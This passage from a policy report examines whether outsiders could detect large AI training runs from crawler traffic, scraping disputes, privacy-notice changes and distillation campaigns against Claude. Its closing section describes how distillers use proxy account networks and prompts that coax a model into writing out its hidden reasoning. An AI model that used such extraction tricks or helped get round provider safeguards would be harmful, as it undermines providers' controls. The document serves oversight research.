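Over those two months, GPTBot's share fell slightly in one series and rose by half in the other. Part of the difference is due to Googlebot, whose share of the wider group fell from 50 to 39 per cent, which raised the other crawlers' shares. The two posts may also have used different samples of customers.

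Radar's 2026 figures use the wide denominator, so GPTBot's 6.2 per cent share in September 2026 is not comparable with its 30 per cent share in May 2025. Comparing the two would exaggerate the decline, making it look like a fall of four fifths. TechnologyChecker's like-for-like figures show a fall of a third, from 12.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.1 per cent a year later. The wide denominator can also understate a change. GPTBot's headline share halved between January and September 2026, but with Googlebot and Bingbot excluded it fell further, from about 24 per cent to 9 per cent.

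Including mixed-purpose crawlers in the total affects training's share of AI crawling just as much. *The crawl-to-click gap* put that share at 79 per cent for July 2025. TechnologyChecker included mixed-purpose crawlers and got 35.7 per cent for the same month, or 42.4 per cent after Cloudflare's latest relabelling.

A crawler's share of traffic can also fall while it fetches more. Bingbot's share of AI and search crawling dropped from 10 to 8.7 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, yet its requests rose by 2 per cent, because total traffic grew by 18 per cent. GPTBot's share halved between January and September 2026. If AI bots' total requests doubled in that time, GPTBot fetched about as much in September as in January. The published shares don't show whether total requests doubled, but growth on that scale is plausible, because training-crawler volume rose by 136 per cent during 2025,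 according to a figure from the bot-defence firm HUMAN Security cited by Elbeyoglu.

Distinct pages would be the best unit for estimating a training set, since ten visits to one page add little new text. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*, Cloudflare counted unique pages in a sample from October and November 2025 and found that Googlebot reached 11.6 per cent of them and GPTBot 3.6 per cent. If a regulator could ask Cloudflare for one regular statistic, it should probably ask for this one, broken down by crawler and with the underlying numbers.

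### Crawler surges and new models

The record of three crawlers offers little evidence that surges in traffic tend to come before large new models, or that quiet periods mean none is on the way. Both would be true if crawler traffic gave useful warning.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and began rolling it out on 3 September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*). GPTBot's share had been shrinking since the winter and was at its lowest point of the year so far in the month of the release. An analyst who found a falling share reassuring would have been least worried in the month the model came out. The signal looks better for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, after GPTBot's requests rose by 305 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025. But no public evidence connects the pages collected in that period to GPT-5 in particular. OpenAI could equally have kept them and used them for Astra, in which case the warning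 came more than a year early and pointed to the wrong model.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs Bytespider, which in May 2024 was the busiest AI-only crawler on Cloudflare's network, with 42 per cent of requests. Bytespider's requests fell by 85 per cent over the next twelve months. During that decline, in January 2025, ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro, then its flagship model. The heavy crawling of early 2024 may have supplied the model's text, which would make it a good warning, but ByteDance may also have got the text elsewhere.

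Bytespider's later surge is also hard to interpret. Its share rose from 5.7 to 10.3 per cent in May 2026, according to TechnologyChecker, and fell to 3.3 per cent by September. In India it made 29.4 per cent of AI-bot requests in July and 8.3 per cent in October. Elbeyoglu points out that a few large sites can determine a whole country's figures, so a surge like India's may come mostly from one crawler's requests to a single large site.

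Anthropic's ClaudeBot produced the sharpest jump of 2026, from 9.9 per cent of AI-bot requests in May to 19.8 per cent in June. If other crawlers' traffic held steady, ClaudeBot's requests grew to about 2.2 times their May level. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, too early for most of that month's pages to have gone into either model. Claude Opus 5 was available by late July, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. The surge came before both, but releases were so close together that almost any surge would have come within a few weeks before one. Elbeyoglu calls the June jump a bulk re-crawl, meaning that Anthropic was refreshing pages it already had. The rise faded within two months, which fits this explanation, but he gives no direct evidence for it.

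These comparisons use release dates because developers seldom say when a pre-training run began. Some publish a cut-off, the date of the most recent training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gives a cut-off of March 2025. But a cut-off only shows when the last pages arrived, not when the run started or when the developer collected the other trillions of tokens. The three cases therefore cannot prove that crawling never rises before a large run, but they do show that someone with only these series could not have identified the months when a developer was preparing for one.

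Crawler traffic data are also noisy. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) found a clear daily cycle in the pages fetched for ChatGPT's users, but traffic from crawlers collecting training data was "somewhat erratic" and had no such pattern. Without a regular baseline, an analyst has trouble telling which months are unusual and therefore where to set an alarm.

### Heavy load and useful text

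Common Crawl's output is public, so its traffic can be used to convert shares of requests roughly into pages. In September 2026 its crawler, CCBot, made about 0.8 per cent of the AI-bot requests on Radar. A new crawler that kept up the pace of Common Crawl's August crawl for four and a half months, long enough to collect the pages for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, would add perhaps one or two percentage points to the total. By comparison, ClaudeBot's share moved by ten points in a single month. The conversion is loose, since the months differ and many sites block CCBot, but the estimate would have to be several times too low for such a crawl to stand out.

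The crawl would be an even smaller share of all web traffic. Working at Common Crawl's pace, the new crawler would fetch about 1,800 pages a second. If a fifth of those pages sat behind Cloudflare, the company would receive about 350 requests a second from it. Cloudflare handled more than 81 million requests a second on average in 2025, so the crawler would account for about four in every million. A regulator reading the public dashboard would miss it, but Cloudflare's engineers could still find it in their own records, where they can track a single name or address.

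The crawls that people notice often stand out for reasons unrelated to how much text they collect. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, described one in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). A single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages in May 2024, almost 10 terabytes of it in one day, and cost the organisation more than $5,000 in bandwidth. A bug made it download the same files repeatedly, and it did not use the standard check for whether a file had changed since the last visit. So although 73 terabytes is coincidentally the size of the text for a 10²⁶ FLOP run under the 20:1 rule, the crawler collected far less distinct text than that.

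A monitor that measured only bytes would have ranked this fault alongside preparations for one of the largest training runs in the world. Counting distinct files would have revealed the fault immediately. Read the Docs could do that because it owned the server and had the log, but an internet provider would have seen only the 73 terabytes of traffic.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, where they are cheap to deliver. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from the central servers. The bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, video and other media had also grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely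 because automated programs were collecting openly licensed pictures.

Wikimedia's costs therefore rise with the breadth of a crawl, which is closer to what a monitor wants to know than the number of bytes. Most of the bytes are pictures, so the byte count is a poor measure of how much text was collected. A developer that wanted only Wikipedia's text could also download it as a few large files that Wikimedia publishes. Heavy crawling of a site like this may come from a developer that wants fresh pages or images, or one that has not looked for the download, so it is weak evidence that a large language model is on the way.

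### How blocking changes the counts

Website owners have two main ways to refuse a crawler, one of which lowers traffic counts while the other can raise them. A crawler that obeys a ban in robots.txt requests only that file, so its traffic drops even though its operator wants the pages as much as before. A firewall returns an error code, usually 403, instead of the page. Radar still counts the request, and it counts any retry as another request.

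Restrictions on crawlers have spread quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 websites whose pages appear in widely used training sets. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had fully closed off around 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions reduce a compliant crawler's traffic most at the sites with the best text, where that traffic would be most useful to a monitor.

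The trend has continued. In June 2025, Cloudflare found rules against GPTBot in the robots.txt files of 312 of 3,816 leading sites (8 per cent). Elbeyoglu's counts from Radar put the figure at 13 per cent in early October 2026 and 17 per cent in early November. Some of the fall in GPTBot's share over the same period could be due to sites blocking it, but Radar's shares cannot distinguish this from OpenAI choosing to crawl less.

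Status codes show when a firewall has refused a request. Sites refused 4.9 per cent of GPTBot's requests in July 2026 and 15.4 per cent in October, while Googlebot's rate stayed at 3.7 per cent. Elbeyoglu left six countries, including Brazil and Japan, out of these figures because their data had moved in step since late September. He suspected one very large source of traffic, most of which ended in errors. The suspected source accounted for about half of the worldwide rise in failed requests, and it would have looked like a surge to anyone who counted requests without checking whether they succeeded.

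Cloudflare's policy changes also break the series. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains. It later announced that, from 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block training crawlers on pages with advertisements but let search crawlers in (Cloudflare, 2026). The original plan also applied the strictest relevant rule to mixed-purpose crawlers, so a site that blocked training would have blocked Googlebot too, as Search Engine Journal explained in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*. Cloudflare had softened this rule by the time the change took effect. According to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026), sites can now disallow training and still leave mixed-use crawlers available for search.

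A company that runs a separate, clearly labelled training crawler thus loses access where Googlebot keeps it. Measured training crawling will tend to fall and mixed-purpose crawling to rise, even if the industry's demand for text has not changed. September's figures moved that way, though training crawling had been falling since June and the new defaults applied for only half the month. The rules also give operators a reason to merge their crawlers, which would make the purpose labels less informative.

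Blocking crawlers may cause the kind of surge that a monitor looks for. Outside the six anomalous countries, CCBot received a page for fewer than one in ten of its requests in October 2026, and sites refused half of its requests outright. If this thins Common Crawl's archive, developers who now download it for free will have more reason to run their own crawlers. The number of new crawlers would then rise even if no one planned a larger model.

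## Finding out who is behind a crawl

A website's log records the address a crawler's requests came from and the name the crawler gives, but a regulator would need to know which organisation sent it and what that organisation will do with the pages. Establishing both is called attribution, and it can fail even when the traffic is obvious. In early 2026, websites large and small saw a surge of automated visits from addresses in Lanzhou, China, some routed through Singapore. According to Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (2026), the two cities accounted for a fifth of the traffic to US government websites over three months, and experts could not explain why the bots seemed to come from Lanzhou.

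### Names, addresses and signatures

The name in the user-agent string is the weakest evidence, because a crawler's operator can write any name there. A browser's name does not prove deceit, however. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an honest operator may have its program present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

Many operators also publish the IP addresses their crawlers use. If a visitor calls itself GPTBot, the site can check whether its address is on OpenAI's list. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the server sends the page to the address that the request came from. But many crawlers run on machines rented from cloud companies. The cloud company lists the address as its own, and Meunier and Major point out that little ties it to whoever is renting the machine. If an address is on no crawler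 operator's list, the site can usually learn only which network it belongs to.

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose that crawlers sign their requests. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The crawler signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. The signature should expire within 24 hours, because anyone who intercepts a request may be able to reuse it at the same site until then. Their proposal is a September 2026 draft, not yet a standard, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

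A valid signature shows that the request was signed with a key published at that web address, but not which organisation controls the address. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major say the protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Signing would let a monitor remove impostors from its counts and follow one crawler reliably across sites and months. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a card giving the bot's identity, purpose and expected request rate, but operators fill in their own cards.

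Even a verified name may not reveal who wanted the page. Cloudflare's Radar dashboard labels a bot "direct" if its operator controls it and "intermediary" if end users can control it. Cloudflare's own Browser Run, which loads pages for the company's customers, is an intermediary. A site owner who checks Browser Run's signature can tell that a Cloudflare customer asked for the page, but not which one.

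### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Names, address lists and signatures all depend on the operator's cooperation. Without it, an investigator can still look for patterns in the traffic. Requests under different names and from different addresses may share enough technical features to suggest that one program made them, but this would not identify the company behind them.

To link a crawl to a company, an investigator can publish a page whose contents appear nowhere else, then check whether the company's product repeats them. This can work within hours if the product looks up pages to answer questions. If the company is collecting training data, the text can appear only after the model has been trained, which is too late to warn of the training run. It may never appear, because models do not reproduce most of their training data.

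The strongest evidence is usually in the records of intermediaries, such as the companies that rented out the machines or carried the requests. These companies may know a customer's legal name and how it paid, but each sees only its own part of the traffic. Discussing the measurement of bots, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that no provider has access to activity across the entire web. To get these records, a regulator would need to know which intermediary to ask and have the power to make it answer.

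### Why a collector may not use its own name

Some operators leave their crawlers undeclared because many sites block the declared ones. Others may want to hide their plans from competitors or avoid paying for a licence. A company can also hide its identity without intending to if it buys data collection as a service.

A residential proxy network passes its customers' requests through household internet connections, so the website sees a household's address. The household's internet provider can identify its subscriber but not the company that requested the page. In an interview quoted in Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026), Grant Slater, a developer at the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, said that scraping traffic often arrives this way. He could only "assume" that the scrapers were gathering training data for AI companies or their suppliers.

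Scraping firms collect pages for clients or sell tools for doing so. Identifying the firm behind a crawl is not enough to establish who wants the data or why, because the firm may have many clients with different purposes. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over the scraping of its posts, names some of the customers that the scraping firm SerpApi lists on its website. They include the AI company Perplexity, but also KPMG, Morgan Stanley, Shopify and the United Nations. A surge in SerpApi's traffic would therefore be poor evidence that anyone was preparing to train a model.

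### Three disputes over scraping

Perplexity runs an answer engine, which searches the web and has a language model write a reply with citations. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reported complaints from customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers and said the company could still get their pages. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers described the pages in detail. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped crawling when it found the ban.

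Cloudflare also attributed to Perplexity 3 to 6 million requests a day that were labeled as coming from a browser, on top of 20 to 25 million from its declared crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare's post does not give a start date for the undeclared crawling, so there is no way to tell how long it went unnoticed.

Perplexity (2025) replied that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also complained that Cloudflare would not explain its method. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* adds that Perplexity said users' questions drove its traffic and denied stealth scraping.

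The test domains are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages that its declared crawlers were not allowed to fetch, but they do not show how many of the disputed requests were Perplexity's. On Cloudflare's figures, between 11 and 23 per cent of the company's requests were undeclared. If the only undeclared requests were the BrowserBase ones that Perplexity admits to, the share was about 0.2 per cent. BrowserBase's customer records could probably show which figure is closer. Without them, a monitor could reasonably conclude that undeclared collection took place, but should not use Cloudflare's estimate of how much.

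Reddit's dispute with Perplexity began in May 2024, when Reddit told the company to stop scraping its discussion forums. Reddit says Perplexity replied that it did not train models on Reddit content and would obey robots.txt, but then increased its citations of Reddit forty-fold. Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's service produced the post's contents. Reddit concluded that the text had come from Google's search results, which show snippets of Reddit posts. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping or proxy firms: SerpApi in Texas, Oxylabs in Lithuania and AWMProxy, which a Russian entity had previously operated.

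The requests went to Google, so Reddit's own logs could not have shown this collection. According to Google's records, obtained by subpoena, the three firms retrieved about 3.1 billion result pages containing Reddit material in the first 13 days of July 2025. SerpApi accounted for 1.8 billion, Oxylabs for 0.8 billion and AWMProxy for 0.5 billion. Google could tell the firms apart, but the counts do not show which client wanted which pages. Reddit later reported a massive increase in requests to its own servers from certain household IP addresses in January 2026. It suspected one of the defendants but did not say which, as Perplexity (2026) pointed out when it asked the court to dismiss the case.

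Perplexity argued that it had not scraped anything and that Reddit's original complaint described it only as a customer of SerpApi. Oxylabs said that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. AWMProxy has not answered, because Reddit has not been able to find it. The judge let the case proceed without AWMProxy, as the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

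On 31 July 2026, the judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's case (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The court found it plausible that SerpApi's tool bypassed SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping out automated visitors, and that Perplexity used the tool (Loeb & Loeb, 2026, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*). In December, the judge also largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). Reddit still has to prove its allegations, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true.

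Google brought its own case against SerpApi in December 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 and alleged that SerpApi quickly found a way around it. SerpApi was easy to identify because it openly sells access to Google's results, but Google still sued only 11 months after the launch. In July 2026 a judge in California dismissed the claims but allowed Google to amend some of them. She found that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard, but not that SearchGuard protected copyrighted work with the copyright owners' permission.

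Both suits relied on the US copyright rule against bypassing technical controls on access to protected work. The judge in Reddit's case distinguished the California ruling partly because Reddit had given more detail about the terms of its licence with Google. Website owners who rely only on robots.txt have a weaker position, since Sookman (2025) reports a December 2025 ruling, in a case against OpenAI, that ignoring robots.txt does not break the copyright rule. Whether a lawsuit survives long enough to reveal a scraper's records can therefore depend on points of copyright law unrelated to the size or danger of a planned model.

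### Archives and books

When a developer trains on someone else's archive, even correctly identifying who ran the crawl doesn't identify the developer. EDRi's *The two sides of web scraping*, from a European digital rights network, says that Common Crawl's collection was one of the basic training sets for GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI has never disclosed what went into GPT-4. Websites whose text reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl would have logged visits from its crawler, CCBot, under that name, with nothing to link them to OpenAI. The archive's host may have a record of who downloads it, but anyone with a copy can pass it on without the host knowing.

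Developers can also get books without crawling. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit three authors filed in August 2024, describes how Anthropic built its library and gives dates for both pirated and purchased copies. A co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate library.

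Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, 21 months after the Library Genesis download. A regulator that knew of the download at the time would have had plenty of warning that the company was gathering text on a large scale. But the ruling that set out the dates came four years after the download, when Anthropic had already released several generations of Claude. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, the seven million copies held about 0.7 trillion tokens, including duplicates. That is about 4 per cent of the text needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run under the 20:1 rule, so even a regulator that learned of the downloads promptly could have inferred little about the size of the run.

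Anthropic later spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The judge held that this was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Buying books involved more outsiders than downloading them, because booksellers filled the orders and contractors handled millions of volumes. Either group could have told a regulator about the collection while it was happening, though they might not have known what model the books were for.

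### Reading the purpose of a known crawler

Knowing who runs a crawler is not enough to tell what the pages are for. Googlebot's requests look the same whether Google wants a page for search or for AI. Cloudflare urges operators to run a separate bot for each activity, which would make declared purposes clearer. But a declared purpose covers only what the operator says it intends at the time of collection, and a company can keep a page it fetched to answer a question and train on it a year later.

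Accounts of the Reddit case differ on what the data was for. Weld says the suit is about content sold to Perplexity for training its models. In its complaint, Reddit describes a database that Perplexity searches to write its answers, using another company's language model. An analyst who has only the traffic has little chance of identifying the purpose if even lawyers and reporters with the court papers describe it differently. A contract is better evidence, since Reddit's licences state what its partners may do with the posts.

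Some scraping has nothing to do with commercial AI. EDRi points to AlgorithmWatch's research on Instagram's algorithm, a study of TikTok by Amnesty International and AI Forensics, and work at the University of Milan on how Pornhub personalises its pages. It suggests judging scraping by the amount of data, the objective and the safeguards. An outsider can estimate only the amount of data. That helps to distinguish these projects, which target particular sites, from a crawl for a large training set, which covers millions. It does not distinguish a training crawl from one for a new search engine, which also needs pages from across the web.

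### Making identification compulsory

A government could require anyone who crawls above a certain volume to register a legal name, sign every request and state its purpose. Signing appears practical, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for users, was already signing its requests in August 2025. Meunier and Major's draft leaves signing optional, which a law could change.

Registration would link each key to an organisation that a regulator can question, which a signature alone does not do. If operators had to use a separate key for each purpose, a company like Google could no longer crawl for both search and training under one name. A false statement of purpose would itself be an offence, so a regulator could act on it without first proving anything about the model. If most large operators complied, there would be less unsigned traffic, and it would be easier to investigate.

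A duty to declare training crawlers would mainly bind companies that already identify themselves or have too much to lose by breaking the law. An operator that ignores robots.txt and hides its name is unlikely to register, and websites would still have to work out who it was before anyone could punish it. The duty could also leave honest operators worse off, because it would make their crawlers easier to block. By October 2026 sites were refusing GPTBot, a declared training crawler, about four times as often as Googlebot. Easier blocking would give developers another reason to use archives, buy data or hire someone else to collect it.

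For this reason, the rule would also need to cover scraping and proxy firms and require them to record their clients. That could work for a firm with an office and a reputation to protect, such as Oxylabs. Although Oxylabs is in Lithuania, the New York court has let most of Reddit's case against it proceed. The rule would do little about AWMProxy, whose operator Reddit could not find to serve with its lawsuit.

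## Data taken from users and from other companies' models

A social network that trains a model on its users' posts already has them on its own machines, so it doesn't request them from other servers as a crawler would. A developer that trains on the answers of a competitor's model does send requests, but only the competitor and any reseller in between can log them. Cloudflare's counts of crawler traffic include neither kind of collection, so a monitor would need other evidence of both.

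### What outsiders can see when a company uses its users' data

When someone posts a photograph or asks a chatbot a question, the data reaches the company as part of the normal service. To train on it, the company copies it from the service's database into a training set within its own network. An internet provider watching the company's connections would notice no difference in a month when the company turned ten years of posts into a training set.

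The company does change what it tells its users. It may add AI training to the purposes in its privacy notice, or introduce a setting that permits training and is on by default. It may start keeping conversations for longer, so that more of them are available when a run begins. It may also notify users of the date it will start using their data. A dated notice is the most useful to a monitor, because the other changes don't show when that will happen.

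### Meta and X in Europe

The best-documented cases come from the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. One national authority takes the lead on each large company. For Meta and X, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because both have their European headquarters in Dublin.

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). It notified users, who had until 26 June to opt out. The DPC raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan (Privacy Laws & Business, *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*). In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, for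 a formal opinion, and received it in December. Meta then revised its plan. It notified users again on 14 April 2025, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and planned to begin training on 27 May. The revised plan covered public posts and people's questions to the Meta AI assistant, but not private messages or the accounts of under-18s.

X added AI training to its privacy notice in September 2023, according to *Irish Regulator Wins Battle Against X’s AI Model* (2024), a blog post from the privacy-software company Syrenis. On 7 May 2024 X began processing European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users who objected had to find the setting and turn it off (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024). Consumer organisations complained, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the Irish Data Protection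 Commission (DPC) applied urgently to the High Court. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed up to 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made that undertaking permanent on 4 September (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

| | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to users | 2024 | September 2023 |
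| Regulator's intervention | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Start of training on European posts | 27 May 2025 (planned) | 7 May 2024 |
| Timing of the intervention | 11 months before the start | 3 months after the start |

The DPC heard of the plan from Meta about three months before the first opt-out deadline and fourteen months before the actual start date. X's privacy notice was public eight months before X began using the posts, but the DPC went to court only after X had been using them for three months. The notice gave no date, so a reader in September 2023 would have learned only that X meant to train a model at some point.

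Even Meta's date is only the day from which the company could use the posts, and a pre-training run that includes them might start the same week or a year later. xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, five days after X's suspension. If X's posts went into that model, the court case came too late to warn of it. Otherwise, it was an early sign of a later model, which X then agreed to train without the posts.

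The pause in Meta's plan was also a misleading signal, because Meta did not need the European posts to build a larger model. In July 2024, a month after the pause, it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, more than any model it had published before.

### What the regulator learned, and why so little of it concerned the model

The DPC learned whose data Meta would use and what kinds of post it would take. To protect people, Meta promised to remove identifying details and to filter both the datasets and the model's output. Outsiders could also tell roughly which products the data was for, since the law firm Goodwin's *Training of Meta’s AI Systems* (2025) names Meta AI and the Llama models. The DPC's statement doesn't give the number of posts or tokens, the model size or the amount of computation.

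Without those numbers, an analyst can do little more than guess. Suppose 200 million European adults had each written 500 public posts and comments of 30 tokens each. That would be 3 trillion tokens, about half of what a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs under the 20:1 rule. If they had written only 50 each, the total would be about a twentieth of what the run needs, but Meta's notice would read the same.

The notices take this form because of companies' duties under the GDPR. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its own interest against those of the people concerned. A company that gathered the data for another purpose, such as running a social network, must also check that training is compatible with that purpose. If the risk to people is high, it must assess the impact on them in advance. The DPC lists a document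 from Meta for each of these three assessments.

The company must also tell people about the new purpose and let them object. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* points out that an AI model retains what it learned in training, so an objection is worth most before training begins. The right to object is therefore the reason to give notice before training. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, used the time between the notice and the start of training to explain these rights to the public in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025), and noted that Meta would use future posts as well as past ones.

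These duties depend on whose data a company uses and why, so they apply equally to a small model that sorts photographs and to the largest language model. A company that trained on pathogen data containing nothing about identifiable people would have no such duties. The DPC also wouldn't hear about training on posts by users outside Europe.

Data protection authorities can order a company to hand over information, inspect its premises and equipment, and ban it from processing personal data. In urgent cases the DPC can ask the High Court for an order under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, as it did with X (Law Society of Ireland, 2024, *X halts data processing for AI model*). An authority could probably justify asking about model size, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. But it can demand only what it needs for its privacy work, and the GDPR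 doesn't require companies to volunteer a FLOP count. That duty would have to come from AI-specific disclosure laws.

Much of the checking also comes late. The Irish DPC required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked, but expected the report in October 2025, five months after training was due to start. National authorities may also respond differently. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentary from an American research centre, interpreted the DPC's statement as implying no objection, while Hamburg's authority opened its own inquiry by sending Meta a hearing letter.

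### Other changes of terms

An outsider would have learned even less about a particular model from changes elsewhere in 2025. In August, Anthropic announced that it would train on its consumer users' chats unless they opted out, and that it would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users originally had until 28 September to choose, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the next day. That model must have finished most of its training before the choice took effect. The change applied to every later Claude model, so it could not have helped anyone predict which would be unusually large.

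In September 2025 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, announced that from 3 November it would train content-generating models on the data of members in Europe and several other places. Like Meta, it gave about six weeks' notice. The stated purpose is consistent with either a small model that suggests messages or a very large one, and an alarm triggered by dated notices would have treated LinkedIn and Meta alike.

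A change of terms is more informative when it comes from a company with no known AI programme, because it shows that the company plans to train a model at all. Established developers are already presumed to be training on user data.

A commercial offer may sometimes be the better clue. In March 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi launched a model called MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial, which it later extended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that Xiaomi may have wanted the surge of foreign developers so it could collect their conversations. Xiaomi replayed those conversations to Claude and saved the answers, mostly just as the trial was ending. Outsiders could see only the trial, and free trials usually have an innocent purpose. Anthropic learned what Xiaomi did with the conversations because they arrived at Anthropic's servers.

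### How a distillation campaign works

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes prompts, sends them to that model, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the answers of the developer's model, and use the grades as reinforcement learning rewards. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Providers often hide or summarise this reasoning, so the prompts may contain tricks for extracting it.

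Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers that want Claude's answers have to use intermediaries. Proxy services, known in the trade as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts under false identities and resell access. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

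### Accounts and exchanges in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report accused seven. All the exchange counts below are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Accounts described in September |
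|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not given | – | not given |

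The seventh company, SenseTime, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' questions and Claude's answers.

The totals aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot if its traffic was spread over the three months.

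Counts of exchanges can change a lot, as they did for Alibaba. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* reports that Anthropic told US senators in June of 28.8 million exchanges since April, through more than 25,000 accounts. By September, the figure for May to July was 151 million. If the earlier count ended when Anthropic sent its letter on 10 June, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.4 million exchanges a day for the next seven weeks for growth alone to explain the difference. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it seems more likely that investigators also traced some older traffic to Alibaba after June.

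Even the largest count is little text by pre-training standards. At 2,000 tokens an answer, 151 million exchanges come to 0.3 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs under the 20:1 rule. Nobody could infer the size of a run from these exchanges, whose value to the developer is in post-training.

### Naming the operators

A model provider has more evidence about who is collecting its data than a website owner does, because its customers need accounts, have to pay, and often reveal in their prompts what they are working on. For its February report, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases checked its conclusions with other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot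 staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans.

The purpose is also easier to establish. Anyone might send a single prompt asking for careful data analysis, but an ordinary customer probably wouldn't send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. That format is convenient for training data but would be an odd thing for a customer to request.

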